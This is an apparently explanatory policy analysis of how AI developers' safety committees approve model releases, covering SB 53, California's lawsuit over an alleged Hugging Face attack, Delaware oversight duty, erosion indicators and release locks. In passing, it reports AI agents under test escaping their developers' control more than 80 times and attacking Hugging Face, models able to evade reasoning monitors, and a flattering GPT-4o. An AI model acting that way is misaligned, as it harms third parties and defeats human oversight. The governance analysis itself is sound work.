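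OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework describes how to rate models from tier 1 to tier 3 on risks that include cyberattacks and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model. But OpenAI gave no such ratings when it released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. It assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework instead, which has no category for loss of control.

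OpenAI told Forlini it was "confident" it had complied with SB 53. It repeated that the Preparedness Framework was the foundation of its approach and said the newer framework explained how its practices fitted particular regulations.

For cyberattacks, OpenAI's answer is fairly convincing. It rated Astra Critical under the Preparedness Framework, and its descriptions of Critical and tier 3 are very similar, so readers lose little by not being told the tier. For loss of control, they have no equivalent rating. A tier 2 model can do complex, sustained work about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection, even when someone monitors its written reasoning. Whether Astra could do this was an important question less than two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

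Each side can cite the framework's wording. In it, OpenAI says that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, and reviews the tiers for each type of risk before accepting the remaining risk. But it promises to use the tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory.

OpenAI can therefore argue that it didn't have to publish a number. It would have more trouble explaining why it published no assessment of loss of control. If it made one under the framework, SB 53 required it to summarize that assessment in the transparency report. If it didn't, it apparently failed to do something it had told the public it was doing. OpenAI might reply that it covered part of the risk by testing whether Astra could speed up AI research, since the framework treats self-improvement as one cause of loss of control.

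Even if the Midas Project is right, a rating might not have delayed Astra. Forlini reports that each tier has its own safeguards. But in the text, OpenAI promises only "appropriate" safeguards, and OpenAI itself decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

In February, the Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI replied that a model rated high for cyber risk needed the extra safeguards only if it could also operate independently for long periods, which it believed this model could not do. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI admitted its wording was "ambiguous". Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, points out that companies choose the rules SB 53 makes them follow. A company that writes a vague rule can later argue for the reading that suits it, at least until a court decides otherwise.

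In 2025, during its legal battle with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed the Midas Project, a long-standing critic, and demanded the names of its funders. According to The San Francisco Standard's *OpenAI targets another nonprofit in surging campaign against critics* (2025), Johnston, then the group's only full-time employee, denied that Musk or Meta had funded it. Anyone can check the group's complaint about Astra by comparing OpenAI's framework with the documents published at launch, so the complaint doesn't depend on the group's independence. But the Midas Project can't itself sue for the penalty. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI two months later, mainly over the Hugging Face attack.

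### What the memorandum lets California enforce

The memorandum that OpenAI signed in October 2025 gives Bonta legal leverage over the company that he lacks over its rivals. If managers released Heron after the SSC had ordered a halt, Bonta could argue that OpenAI had broken a binding agreement and ask a court to enforce it.

That is as close as any outside authority comes to enforcing the third duty, but it works only if the SSC uses its power. If the SSC approved Heron or said nothing, Bonta would have no refusal to enforce. He could still ask whether OpenAI had given the SSC enough staff and information to do its job. He also supervises charities with assets in California, so he can investigate whether the OpenAI Foundation is serving its charitable purpose.

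When California Attorney General Bonta accepted OpenAI's reorganisation, he said his office had won concessions to ensure that the company would prioritise safety (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). In May 2026, a coalition of more than 50 labour, charitable and civic groups asked him to revisit the deal because of evidence from Musk's lawsuit (Economic Security Project, *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition*, 2026).

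### California's lawsuit over Hugging Face

California Attorney General Bonta announced an investigation into OpenAI in September 2026 and served a subpoena on 30 September. On 16 November he sued the company and the OpenAI Foundation, whose board includes the SSC. The cover of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53.

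In the unfair competition claim, Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight, while failing to follow its own internal policies. If a court agrees, a company could be liable for misleading people about its safety rules even where SB 53 doesn't require it to follow them. The nuisance claim doesn't depend on what OpenAI promised. Bonta argues that unsafe testing endangers the public and that the social value of the testing doesn't justify the potential harm.

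According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but disclosed only 27 of these incidents publicly. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are incidents the company reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

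Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. He says it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If that is true, even a state with subpoena power has struggled to learn what happened inside the company, and an outside critic has much less chance of finding out.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). Other companies have disclosed similar incidents, and Bonta said in September that he was also examining Anthropic, according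 to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

Bonta is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be only $400,000. It could be far higher if the court counted each person OpenAI had misled as a separate violation. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations.

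The court orders Bonta wants, which would change OpenAI's practices, may matter more than the money. A judge could, for example, forbid certain tests unless staff monitor them, and could punish the company for contempt if it disobeyed. Such an order would be harder for OpenAI to override than any refusal by its own reviewers. But Bonta first has to prove his case, which challenges how OpenAI tests its models, not a decision to overrule its reviewers.

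### Federal and other state action

On 14 October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, served civil investigative demands on OpenAI and Anthropic. These are legal orders to hand over evidence and do not amount to an accusation. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, the FTC wants documents on the companies' safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. It is investigating whether leading AI companies are putting consumers at risk in breach of federal law.

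The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. If the company behind Heron told customers that no model went on sale without its committee's approval, and then released Heron without that approval, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive. It would have a much weaker case if the company had accurately described the committee as advisory, so companies have an incentive to promise less, as they do under SB 53.

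In August 2026, 15 state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, told OpenAI to preserve its records of the Hugging Face attack, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). In a suit he filed in June, Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new products without safety standards that a third party has approved (Mother Jones). If the court agreed, a third party would have to approve the standards, though not necessarily each release.

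### Europe, New York, Illinois and the White House

The European Union has the strongest direct power over a release. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. From August 2026, the Commission can also fine these developers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Heron's company had an annual turnover of $10 billion, the maximum fine would be $300 million. Even a 10 percent chance of that fine would have an expected cost of $30 million, and would lower the highest risk at which the company would still want to release Heron from 25 percent to 10 percent.

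Companies can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They must also assign responsibility for overseeing and managing those risks, advising on them, and checking that the controls work. The code suggests giving oversight to a board committee, and OpenAI has given it to the directors of its Irish subsidiary. But a company can fill all these roles without letting anyone who holds them veto a release.

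New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles SB 53 but gives large developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Its penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill the legislature first passed in 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law, which emphasizes disclosure.

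Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits, which could help with a weakness in California's approach. An auditor with access to internal records could find that Heron's company had skipped a required test, while an outsider with only the published report might not. But if the company's framework lets the chief executive overrule the committee, an auditor who found that the chief executive had done so would have no breach to report.

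The six companies that signed the White House accord of September 2026 agreed to have an outside auditor as well as a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignored its auditor would face no penalty under it. The FTC might still have a case if the company had told consumers it was complying.

### Directors' duty of oversight in Delaware

Shareholders may be able to sue directors who paid no attention to safety. OpenAI's for-profit company and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, and Delaware's courts require directors to make a good-faith effort to oversee the company's most important risks. The duty dates from the *Caremark* case of 1996. Directors can breach it by having no system for learning about such risks, or by having one and consciously ignoring it.

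The leading modern case, *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), concerned Blue Bell Creameries, an ice-cream maker. In 2015 its products caused an outbreak of listeria, a bacterial infection, and three people died. A shareholder alleged that the board had no committee for food safety, no regular discussion of it and no procedure for managers to pass on warnings. Managers had received reports of contamination, but the board's minutes recorded no discussion of them.

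A lower court dismissed the suit, but Delaware's Supreme Court allowed it to proceed. The directors argued that the company had followed food regulations and undergone inspections. The court replied that this did not show the board itself was monitoring safety, which was "mission critical" for a company that sold only ice cream. AI safety is arguably just as central to a company whose main product is a powerful model.

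In 2021 a Delaware judge applied the same reasoning to Boeing after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. Shareholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and did not regularly discuss it. They also alleged that after the first crash, the directors treated the plane's safety mainly as a public relations problem. The judge let the claims against the directors go ahead on both grounds, and the case settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

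Neither ruling made directors liable simply for taking a bad risk. Delaware's courts generally respect a decision that directors made in good faith, on adequate information and without a conflict of interest, even if the result is disastrous. Otherwise judges would have to decide in hindsight which risks were worth taking, and directors might refuse worthwhile ones. Judges can much more easily establish from minutes and emails that a board never asked about safety.

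Suppose Heron's board hears from its safety committee that the risk is 15 percent, debates the warning and approves the release. The directors are probably safe from this kind of claim. They would be more exposed to one if they had no way of hearing about the risk, although the public would face the same risk. The duty therefore gives companies a good reason to set up safety committees and send their reports to the board, but much less reason to give those committees a veto.

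Directors also may not knowingly let a company break the law, even if the profit would exceed the fine. SB 53 makes this more important because it legally requires a company to follow its published framework. If that framework required a committee's approval and the directors knowingly released Heron without it, shareholders could sue them for any loss the company suffered as a result. People harmed by Heron could not bring that claim, because the directors owe their duty to the company, which would normally receive any damages.

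## How can outsiders and staff tell that approval power is eroding?

Staff can detect erosion by counting how many launches go through the full review each year and how often the review changes the outcome. Outsiders usually don't have the company records needed to make these counts, so they have to rely on launch dates, published documents, staff departures and court records.

Both groups need figures from at least two periods, because a committee that was always weak is not losing power.

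### Ten indicators

| Indicator | Definition | Source of data | Who can see it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reviews | Share of all launches that passed every check in the review | List of launches and the review log | Committee and auditors; the public sees only the launches | More of the launches are minor updates |
| Waivers | Share of launches in scope that skipped a required check with permission | Waiver log | Committee and whoever grants waivers | An old check makes no sense for a new kind of product |
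| Overrides | Launches that went ahead despite a refusal or an adverse recommendation | Committee's recommendations and the final decisions | Committee and leadership; at OpenAI, also employees who ask for a summary | New evidence answered the objection |
| Time to review | Days between the final test report and the launch | Dates of the report and the launch | Testers and committee | Reviewers saw most of the results in earlier drafts |
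| Late documents | Share of promised safety documents that came out after the launch or not at all | Company's website and archived copies of it | Anyone | Publication would have exposed a flaw that staff had not yet repaired |
| Changed decisions | Share of reviews that led to a delay, a restriction or a change to the product | Minutes and successive launch plans | Committee and product team | Teams fix problems before the review |
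| Late rule changes | Changes to a safety rule in the 30 days before a launch that the rule affects | Successive versions of the rule | Anyone, if the rule is public | The new model exposed a mistake in the rule |
| Staff turnover | Share of testers and reviewers who leave in a year | Staff records, press reports and professional profiles | Company; outsiders see only part of it | Rivals offer better pay |
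| Meetings | Number of committee meetings, and share of launches that members discussed before the decision | Calendar and minutes | Members and board | Members settle routine cases in writing |
| Budget | Staff, money and computing power per review | Internal accounts | Managers and committee | Automation has made the tests cheaper |

Late documents and late rule changes are the only two signs that outsiders can measure with much confidence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives an example of a missing document from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that describes a model and its test results, although it had committed to sharing such results. The model also exceeded limits on hacking ability that xAI had set in a draft of its framework. xAI removed those limits from the final version, published in August.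 The removal came after the launch, so it doesn't meet the table's definition of a late rule change. The limits weren't binding because they were only in a draft, and neither event involved a committee. But both events give outsiders a reason to ask how firmly xAI would hold to its other rules.

A rule change can also make later erosion harder to detect. Google DeepMind named three internal councils in version 2.0 of its framework, and in version 3.0 it replaced their names with the phrase "appropriate governance function". The councils may be doing the same work as before, but outsiders who want to check that the right people approved a model no longer know whose approval to ask about.

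The time a committee has for review depends on whether it is measured to the internal launch or the public one. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), OpenAI indicated that outside testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. Suppose that staff start using Heron on the 6th of the month, the outside testers report on the 20th and the public launch is on the 30th. The committee has ten days to consider the report before customers get the model, but the report arrives 14 days after internal use began. A company that tracks only public launches would record just the ten days.

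People can test the innocent explanations. If testers are leaving for better pay elsewhere, engineers with similar skills in other departments should be leaving at about the same rate. If automation explains a smaller budget, the committee should be getting its results sooner and in at least as much detail. Erosion is the more likely explanation when several indicators worsen together and the innocent explanations fail these tests.

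Managers can also improve an indicator without improving the review. If a company rewards its committee for changing decisions, members can ask for a trivial change to every product. If it sets a target for the number of full reviews, staff can rush the reviews to meet it. So anyone who relies on the indicators should also read a few of the underlying cases.

### A worked log

Suppose the company behind Heron logs its launches. Its rule requires the committee to approve every new model and every major update, and the rule stays the same for two years. All the numbers are invented.

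| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| All launches | 10 | 20 |
| Launches in scope | 9 | 10 |
| Waived | 1 | 4 |
| Fully reviewed | 8 | 6 |
| Share of all launches fully reviewed | 80% | 30% |

Launches without a full review rose from 2 to 14. People would miss this increase if they read only the rule or counted only completed reviews, which fell modestly from 8 to 6.

The share fell because the company treated fewer of its launches as in scope and waived more reviews. If only the scope had shrunk, from 90 to 50 percent of launches, the committee would have fully reviewed about 44 percent of launches. If only waivers had become more common, rising from one in nine to four in ten, it would have fully reviewed 54 percent. The narrower scope therefore reduced the share more, and a committee that tracked only its waivers would miss that change.

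With so few launches, the rise in waivers could be chance. If the five waivers had fallen at random among the 19 launches in scope, at least four would have landed in year two about 18 percent of the time. Chance is a much weaker explanation for the fall in the share of all launches that got a full review. If the 14 full reviews had fallen at random among all 30 launches, at least eight would have landed in year one only about 1.3 percent of the time.

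Even so, the company may have done nothing wrong. It might have started releasing many small fixes that never needed a review. An auditor could check this by applying the year-one standard to the ten launches that the company left out of scope in year two.

If all ten updates classed as minor really were minor, the committee fully reviewed 6 of the 10 launches it should have, compared with 8 of 9 the year before. Waivers account for the whole decline, so the auditor would next read the reasons for them and check who granted them. If four of the ten updates turned out to be major, the committee fully reviewed only 6 of 14 launches, or 43 percent, and someone had been misclassifying major updates.

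### What a record without refusals shows

Suppose a committee has approved 20 launches in a row. An outsider is considering whether the committee's approval binds and it refuses 10 percent of launches, or whether it never refuses any.

If a committee refuses 10 percent of launches and decides each one independently, the probability that it approves 20 in a row is 0.9^20, or about 12 percent. If it never refuses, the probability is 100 percent. A record of 20 straight approvals is therefore evidence that the committee never refuses, since the record is about eight times as likely in that case.

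How much this should change the outsider's view depends on what they believed before. Someone who thought the two possibilities equally likely should now be about 89 percent confident that the committee never refuses. Someone who began 90 percent confident that the committee's approval was binding should now be about 48 percent confident that it never refuses.

The calculation overstates the evidence if the decisions were not independent. Suppose the 20 launches were four versions each of five models, and the committee in effect decided once per model. The probability that a binding committee would refuse none of them is then 0.9^5, or 59 percent, and the likelihood ratio in favour of a committee that never refuses is only 1.7 to 1.

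The inference is even weaker because people who expect a refusal change their proposal first, as Cameron and McCarty showed for the presidential veto. Suppose 10 percent of launches, as product teams first plan them, would fail the committee's standard. The more of these the teams fix before review, the fewer the committee has to refuse.

| Share of failing launches that teams fix beforehand | Committee's refusal rate | Chance of 20 approvals in a row | Odds in favour of a committee that never refuses |
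|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 12% | 8 to 1 |
| Half | 5% | 36% | 2.8 to 1 |
| 80 percent | 2% | 67% | 1.5 to 1 |
| All | 0% | 100% | 1 to 1 |

In the last row, a committee with a strong and well-understood veto has the same record as one that approves everything, so an outsider cannot tell from the approvals which kind of committee it is.

The teams' planning records can restore some of the lost information. In the row for 80 percent, teams change 8 percent of launches to meet the committee's standard, and the committee refuses another 2 percent. Someone who can read both sets of records should find a change or a refusal in 10 percent of launches. If they find none in 20 launches, the odds return to 8 to 1 in favour of the committee having no effect.

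Staff can judge whether the committee still changes what teams do much better than outsiders can, because they know why a team dropped a feature or added a safeguard. Finding no such changes is stronger evidence that the committee has lost its power than finding some is that it has kept it, since a team may also follow good advice from a committee that cannot stop it. The most useful evidence is an expensive change that the team's managers had opposed.

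A committee that never refuses a launch may still have the power to refuse one. It may have seen only safe products, or its members may be lenient. Zico Kolter testified that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) had formally requested two delays. His testimony shows that the SSC has objected, but it is not enough to estimate how often the SSC would object to a launch that managers badly wanted.

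### How the SaferAI study scores oversight

Outsiders who can't see a company's records can use published ratings. Most of these grade what companies have written about oversight, so they can show that a rule is weak or has been openly changed, but they are poorly suited to detecting erosion.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, scores twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance, which includes decision-making and oversight. Each area counts for a quarter of the overall score, and the criteria within an area have different weights.

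Each company gets a score from 0 to 100 percent on each criterion, where 0 means its framework does not mention the subject. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "may consider". One researcher scored governance, another scored the other three areas, and two more then checked all the scores for consistency. The researchers published their reasons and supporting quotations for all 780 scores, so readers can see how they reached each one.

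Overall scores ran from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent. In governance, the median was 20 percent and the best available practices added up to 75 percent. The researchers suggest that companies could borrow many of these practices from older industries but have not done so. (SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, which came second in governance with 38 percent. The study discloses this.)

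The detailed scores show how little the study can reveal about approval power. OpenAI got 90 percent for having an advisory committee, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), but only 50 percent for whether anyone can challenge management. On the second criterion, the researchers noted that OpenAI's leadership can decide without SAG. A reader who saw only the 90 percent might think SAG could stop a release.

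The overall score also changes little when oversight changes. If OpenAI deleted every sentence about governance from its framework, its governance score would fall from 35 percent to zero, but its overall score only from 33 to about 25 percent. Neither score would change if OpenAI kept every sentence and ignored them all. The researchers acknowledge that they may overrate companies that make detailed promises and break them, and underrate those that do more than they publish.

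Scoring companies' policies repeatedly can at least detect changes made openly. Google DeepMind's score for advice and challenge fell when it stopped naming its three councils. xAI's scores for outside checks fell after it replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments. The researchers note that such a change need not mean weaker practice, but that outsiders cannot easily tell without a published reason. The study assessed Anthropic's policy as of May 2025, so Anthropic's scores do not reflect its later decision to drop the commitment to pause.

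### What the AI Safety Index adds

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades companies' practices as well as their documents. Its Summer 2026 index covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six areas, ranging from performance on safety tests to whistleblower protection. The index uses evidence up to 3 June 2026 and was still the edition listed on the institute's home page in early December.

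Seven outside experts read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew best. The institute averaged the grades within each area, then averaged the six areas. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator within an area, and the institute keeps the individual grades confidential. Readers therefore can't work out how much OpenAI's grade fell because its leadership can override SAG, though the institute recommends removing that power.

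The index and the SaferAI study both cover five of the companies.

| Company | Governance score in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* | Governance and accountability grade from the Future of Life Institute | Safety frameworks grade from the Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | B | B- |
| OpenAI | 35% | C | C+ |
| xAI | 16% | F | D |
| Meta | 15% | D+ | C- |
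| Google DeepMind | 12% | C- | C |

Google DeepMind comes last in the study but third in both columns of the index, largely because the ratings measure different things. Three of the index's four indicators for governance and accountability concern whistleblowing, and the fourth concerns the company's legal structure and mandate. The index treats the power to stop a release as part of safety frameworks. There the experts criticised Google DeepMind for a lack of clear decision-making authority, and the institute could not tell which internal body, if any, can halt a deployment independently of the executives. The comments are therefore a better guide to approval power than the grades.

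The institute also surveyed companies on how far they had implemented their frameworks. Google DeepMind said it had fully implemented its framework, and Anthropic and Meta said they had substantially implemented theirs. OpenAI chose "Published & Implementation in progress", about a year after it had published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI may have been behind the others, or it may have read the question more strictly. If parts of its review were not yet working, a failure to follow them would not count as erosion, because those parts did not yet have any power.

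Answers like these could help outsiders follow a committee's work from year to year, but the institute can't verify them and has to assume that official statements are truthful. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the grades are based largely on public material and that only five of the nine companies answered the survey.

Small changes in a grade mean little. The index's table lowered OpenAI from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, although the accompanying text still gives it a C+. Its numerical score was 2.28, just below the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+. The institute had also added two indicators and a new expert since the previous edition. Any of these could explain a one-step fall, so it doesn't show that SAG or the SSC lost power.

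The index also predates the attack on Hugging Face in July, the reorganisation of OpenAI's safety teams that month, and the dismissal of three of OpenAI's safety researchers in October.

### What campaigners can see

The *OpenAI Report Card*, from an advocacy coalition, grades OpenAI's conduct over a year against the company's October 2025 agreement with California. This lets it capture events that a rating of documents would miss, such as the breakup of a safety team or doubts about whether the SSC has enough staff. It also uses evidence from Musk's lawsuit to list deals between OpenAI and companies in which OpenAI's executives or directors hold stakes. Outsiders might not have obtained this information without the trial.

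The coalition criticises OpenAI for dropping explicit references to safety from its mission statement during the reorganisation. By itself this is a weak indicator, because the agreement with California gives the SSC the power to halt releases regardless of the mission statement. The coalition also counts four dissolved safety teams, which is closer to the turnover indicator, but counting the people who test models and review the results before and after each change would be more informative.

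The coalition openly campaigns against OpenAI's structure, and its choice of subjects reflects that. It also covers a single company, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI is doing worse than its rivals. Its claims are still useful when they give a date, a name or a document that someone else can check. The same is true of the missing risk ratings that Forlini reported.

Outside evaluators embedded in a company could see far more than any of these raters. Zvi notes in *AI #197* that OpenAI has announced it will allow at least some form of embedded evaluators. They could calculate most of the ten indicators if they can read the review log and the waivers. If they can only test models, they will learn how dangerous the models are but not whether anyone listens to the committee.

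### The indicators and the Deployment Safety Board

The three alleged episodes involving OpenAI and Microsoft's joint Deployment Safety Board (DSB) show which indicators would have been useful. The table assumes that the accounts are accurate and the DSB kept a complete log, which is uncertain.

| Episode | What the indicators would have shown | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three enhancements to GPT-4 | The DSB had approved one of the three | DSB members, and the directors if they had seen the log | In the winter of 2022, when Altman told the directors that it had approved all three |
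| Microsoft's test in India | A release with neither an approval nor a waiver | Anyone who knew of the test and could read the log | Once the test had begun |
| GPT-4 Turbo | A waiver that Altman described but nobody had recorded | Murati and Kwon | Before the launch, in time to send the model through the review |

In each case the warning would have come from a mismatch between two records, or between a record and what someone said. Yearly percentages would have been much less useful, because three episodes in about a year are too few to show a trend and the directors needed to know about the enhancements at the time.

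The India test would also have been easy to miss in OpenAI's own figures. If Microsoft ran the test, it would have appeared on Microsoft's list of releases and perhaps not on OpenAI's. A joint body can rely on the share of launches fully reviewed only if both companies report every release to the person who keeps the log and agree that a limited test with a working model counts as a release.

The GPT-4 Turbo case would not have shown up in most of the indicators. The model nearly skipped review, but because Murati checked the claim that it was exempt and sent it to the DSB, the log would record a complete review and no waiver. To preserve evidence of such cases, staff would have to record every claim that a launch is exempt, including those that turn out to be wrong.

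The public indicators would have been almost useless to outsiders. OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework only in December 2023, so for most of the time the DSB existed, outsiders had no framework to compare with the company's conduct. The public did not hear Murati's sworn account until May 2026, more than two years after the DSB's last known reviews.

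## What would make approval harder to get round?

A company that controls its own servers and employs its own reviewers can always release a model without its safety committee's approval if its leaders are determined enough. Safeguards can still make this slower, more expensive and harder to hide. As in the Heron example, the more a company loses by overruling its committee, the wider the range of risks over which the committee's veto holds.

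### A release lock and a default of waiting

Before customers can use a model, engineers have to copy its weights to the servers that run the product. A release lock is a program that blocks this step unless it finds the committee's digital signature. Software companies already use similar controls to stop programmers from publishing code that no colleague has approved.

Each signature should apply to one exact file, which the lock identifies by a fingerprint computed from its contents. The company could then no longer avoid review by calling the next version of Heron an update, because the new file would have a different fingerprint. The lock should also cover settings and connected tools, since these can make a product more dangerous without any change to the weights.

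The main drawback is delay when something goes wrong. If Heron starts giving dangerous answers on a Saturday, staff should not have to wait until Monday for a signature. They should be free to withdraw a model or return to the last approved version, and to make a small repair under a temporary permit that expires after a few days.

The engineers who maintain a lock can usually open it, so they should work outside the product division. The board's safety committee should also get an alert whenever someone bypasses the lock. A lock has no effect on copies held elsewhere. Microsoft evidently had its own working copy of GPT-4, so a lock at OpenAI would not have prevented the alleged test in India. A lock on public releases would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack either, because the attack came from models under test inside OpenAI.

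With a lock in place, the model stays where it is if the committee says nothing, even if managers have set a launch date before the test results arrive. But if the committee can review 12 releases a year and the company plans 20, managers will be tempted to classify the other eight as minor. They might also introduce a deadline after which silence counts as approval, which would again let models be released without a decision. It would be better to send cases still undecided at the deadline to the board.

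### The 2023 exemption claim under a release lock

Mira Murati testified that she had checked Sam Altman's claim that OpenAI's lawyers had exempted a new model, probably GPT-4 Turbo, from review by the Deployment Safety Board (DSB). With a release lock and a written register of waivers, the same claim would have led to these steps:

1. An engineer tries to release GPT-4 Turbo. The lock finds neither the DSB's approval nor a waiver in the register, so it stays closed.
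2. Altman's message cannot open it. Someone has to request a waiver in writing, naming the model, the check to skip and the reason.
3. The request goes to the company's top lawyer, who either signs it or replies that his department made no such decision.
4. If he signs, the DSB and the directors receive a copy and have five working days to object. The waiver covers only this version and expires after 90 days.
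5. If he refuses, the model goes to the DSB.

On Murati's account, the model would have gone to review either way, but the review would not have depended on a senior executive being willing to doubt the chief executive. If Altman had simply misunderstood the lawyers, the form would have cleared up the mistake without anyone having to accuse him of lying. The register would also have shown who granted what, which was still disputed in court in 2026.

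The lock would have opened if the lawyer had signed under pressure or in error. The five days for objections would then have been the last chance to stop the release.

### Waivers that expire, and NASA's technical authority

An expiry date makes people reconsider a waiver, which should help to stop exceptions from becoming normal. This wasn't enough before the Challenger accident. Each of the booster manager's waivers covered a single flight, but he kept granting new ones. Renewing a waiver should therefore require new evidence and the signature of someone more senior or more independent than the person who first granted it. This takes up senior people's time, and they may start signing renewals in batches without reading them.

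NASA tried to solve this problem after it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. Foam had struck the shuttles on earlier flights, and managers had come to tolerate it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) recommended an independent engineering authority responsible for technical requirements and all waivers. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, a member of the board, as Warwick reported for FlightGlobal.

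NASA's chief engineer gave this authority to named experts, each responsible for a system, such as the orbiter, or for an engineering discipline. They did not report to programme managers, and their funding came from an agency-wide pool. A part that did not meet a technical requirement could be used only if one of these experts approved the exception. Disputes with programme managers about human safety could go to NASA headquarters.

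After about a year, a new head of NASA moved the authority into the agency's existing engineering departments. Programme managers still could not change the safety requirements. Before each flight, the engineers certified that the requirements were safe, the programme manager certified that the shuttle met them, and safety staff certified that the manager had complied.

The shuttle flew 22 more missions without losing another crew, but this is weak evidence that the new system worked. At the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row was about 68 percent. NASA also made other safety changes after the accident.

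An AI company could separate the people who set a requirement from the people who have to meet it. But an independent reviewer also has to be willing to object. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that safety staff had not spoken up about the foam, and so had not acted as the check they were meant to be.

### Written reasons and direct access to data

A decision-maker who overrules a committee should have to explain in writing why the evidence for release is stronger. Such a rule would have been useful when OpenAI launched the flattering version of GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts. The explanation takes little time to write, but it could be used in a lawsuit, so lawyers may recommend vague wording. Managers can also avoid this requirement by persuading the committee to soften its advice first. To make that harder, members could record their individual conclusions before they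 meet management.

The explanation should go to someone outside management, as happens in some medical trials. Many trials have a data monitoring committee, a small group of independent experts who review the results during the trial and advise whether to continue. The protocol of one bowel cancer trial, *Perioperative systemic therapy and cytoreductive surgery with HIPEC versus upfront cytoreductive surgery*, lets the trial's leaders reject this advice, but they must notify the ethics committee if they do.

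The same protocol sets limits in advance. After the first 80 patients, the trial ends if fewer than half of those receiving the experimental treatment complete their surgery, or if their rate of major complications is at least 20 percent higher than in the comparison group. An AI company could also decide before testing which results would stop a launch. Managers would then find it harder to explain away a bad score.

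Monitoring committees also have information that nobody else in the trial has. *Protecting Clinical Trial Participants and Protecting Data Integrity* describes how, in early trials, the investigators or funders often did the monitoring and many people knew the results as they came in. Confidentiality has since become the norm. In a trial of a tuberculosis skin test, *Randomised controlled trial to evaluate the effectiveness of using the RD-1-based C-Tb*, only the monitoring committee sees the results for each group of patients. A separate steering committee makes the final decision, but it can't easily dispute advice based on results it hasn't seen, so the monitoring committee has much of what Aghion and Tirole call real authority.

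Interim reviews seldom end a trial because of harm. *The use of interim data and Data Monitoring Committee recommendations* covers 586 trials that reported an interim analysis. Of these, 444 continued as planned, 53 stopped early because the treatment was clearly beneficial, 28 stopped because continuing seemed futile, and 22, or about 4 percent, stopped because of harm. The figures don't measure how often a trial's leaders rejected their monitors' advice, and some trial reports did not mention a monitoring committee.

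AI developers need test results to improve the model, but a company can hold back a final set of tests and send those results to the committee first. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes a similar arrangement, in which a separate team tests a model with prompts its developers have not seen before it is deployed.

Giving the committee direct access to data would make it harder for managers to withhold or misreport results. But it would also give more people access to sensitive information, and the committee would need experts who can interpret the data. Managers could still avoid an awkward result by not running the test that would reveal it, so the committee should also be able to order tests.

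### A protected budget and Meta's Oversight Board

Before the Columbia accident, NASA's safety offices depended on money from the programmes they checked. A programme could limit how much checking it paid for, and safety staff had a reason to be sympathetic to it. Giving an AI company's safety teams a budget that the product side can't cut would remove this pressure. It would also make it harder to weaken a committee by breaking up the teams that supply its evidence, though the company would lose some ability to control waste. Managers could still move the best testers to other projects or deny the remaining ones computing power, so the protection should cover staff and computers too.

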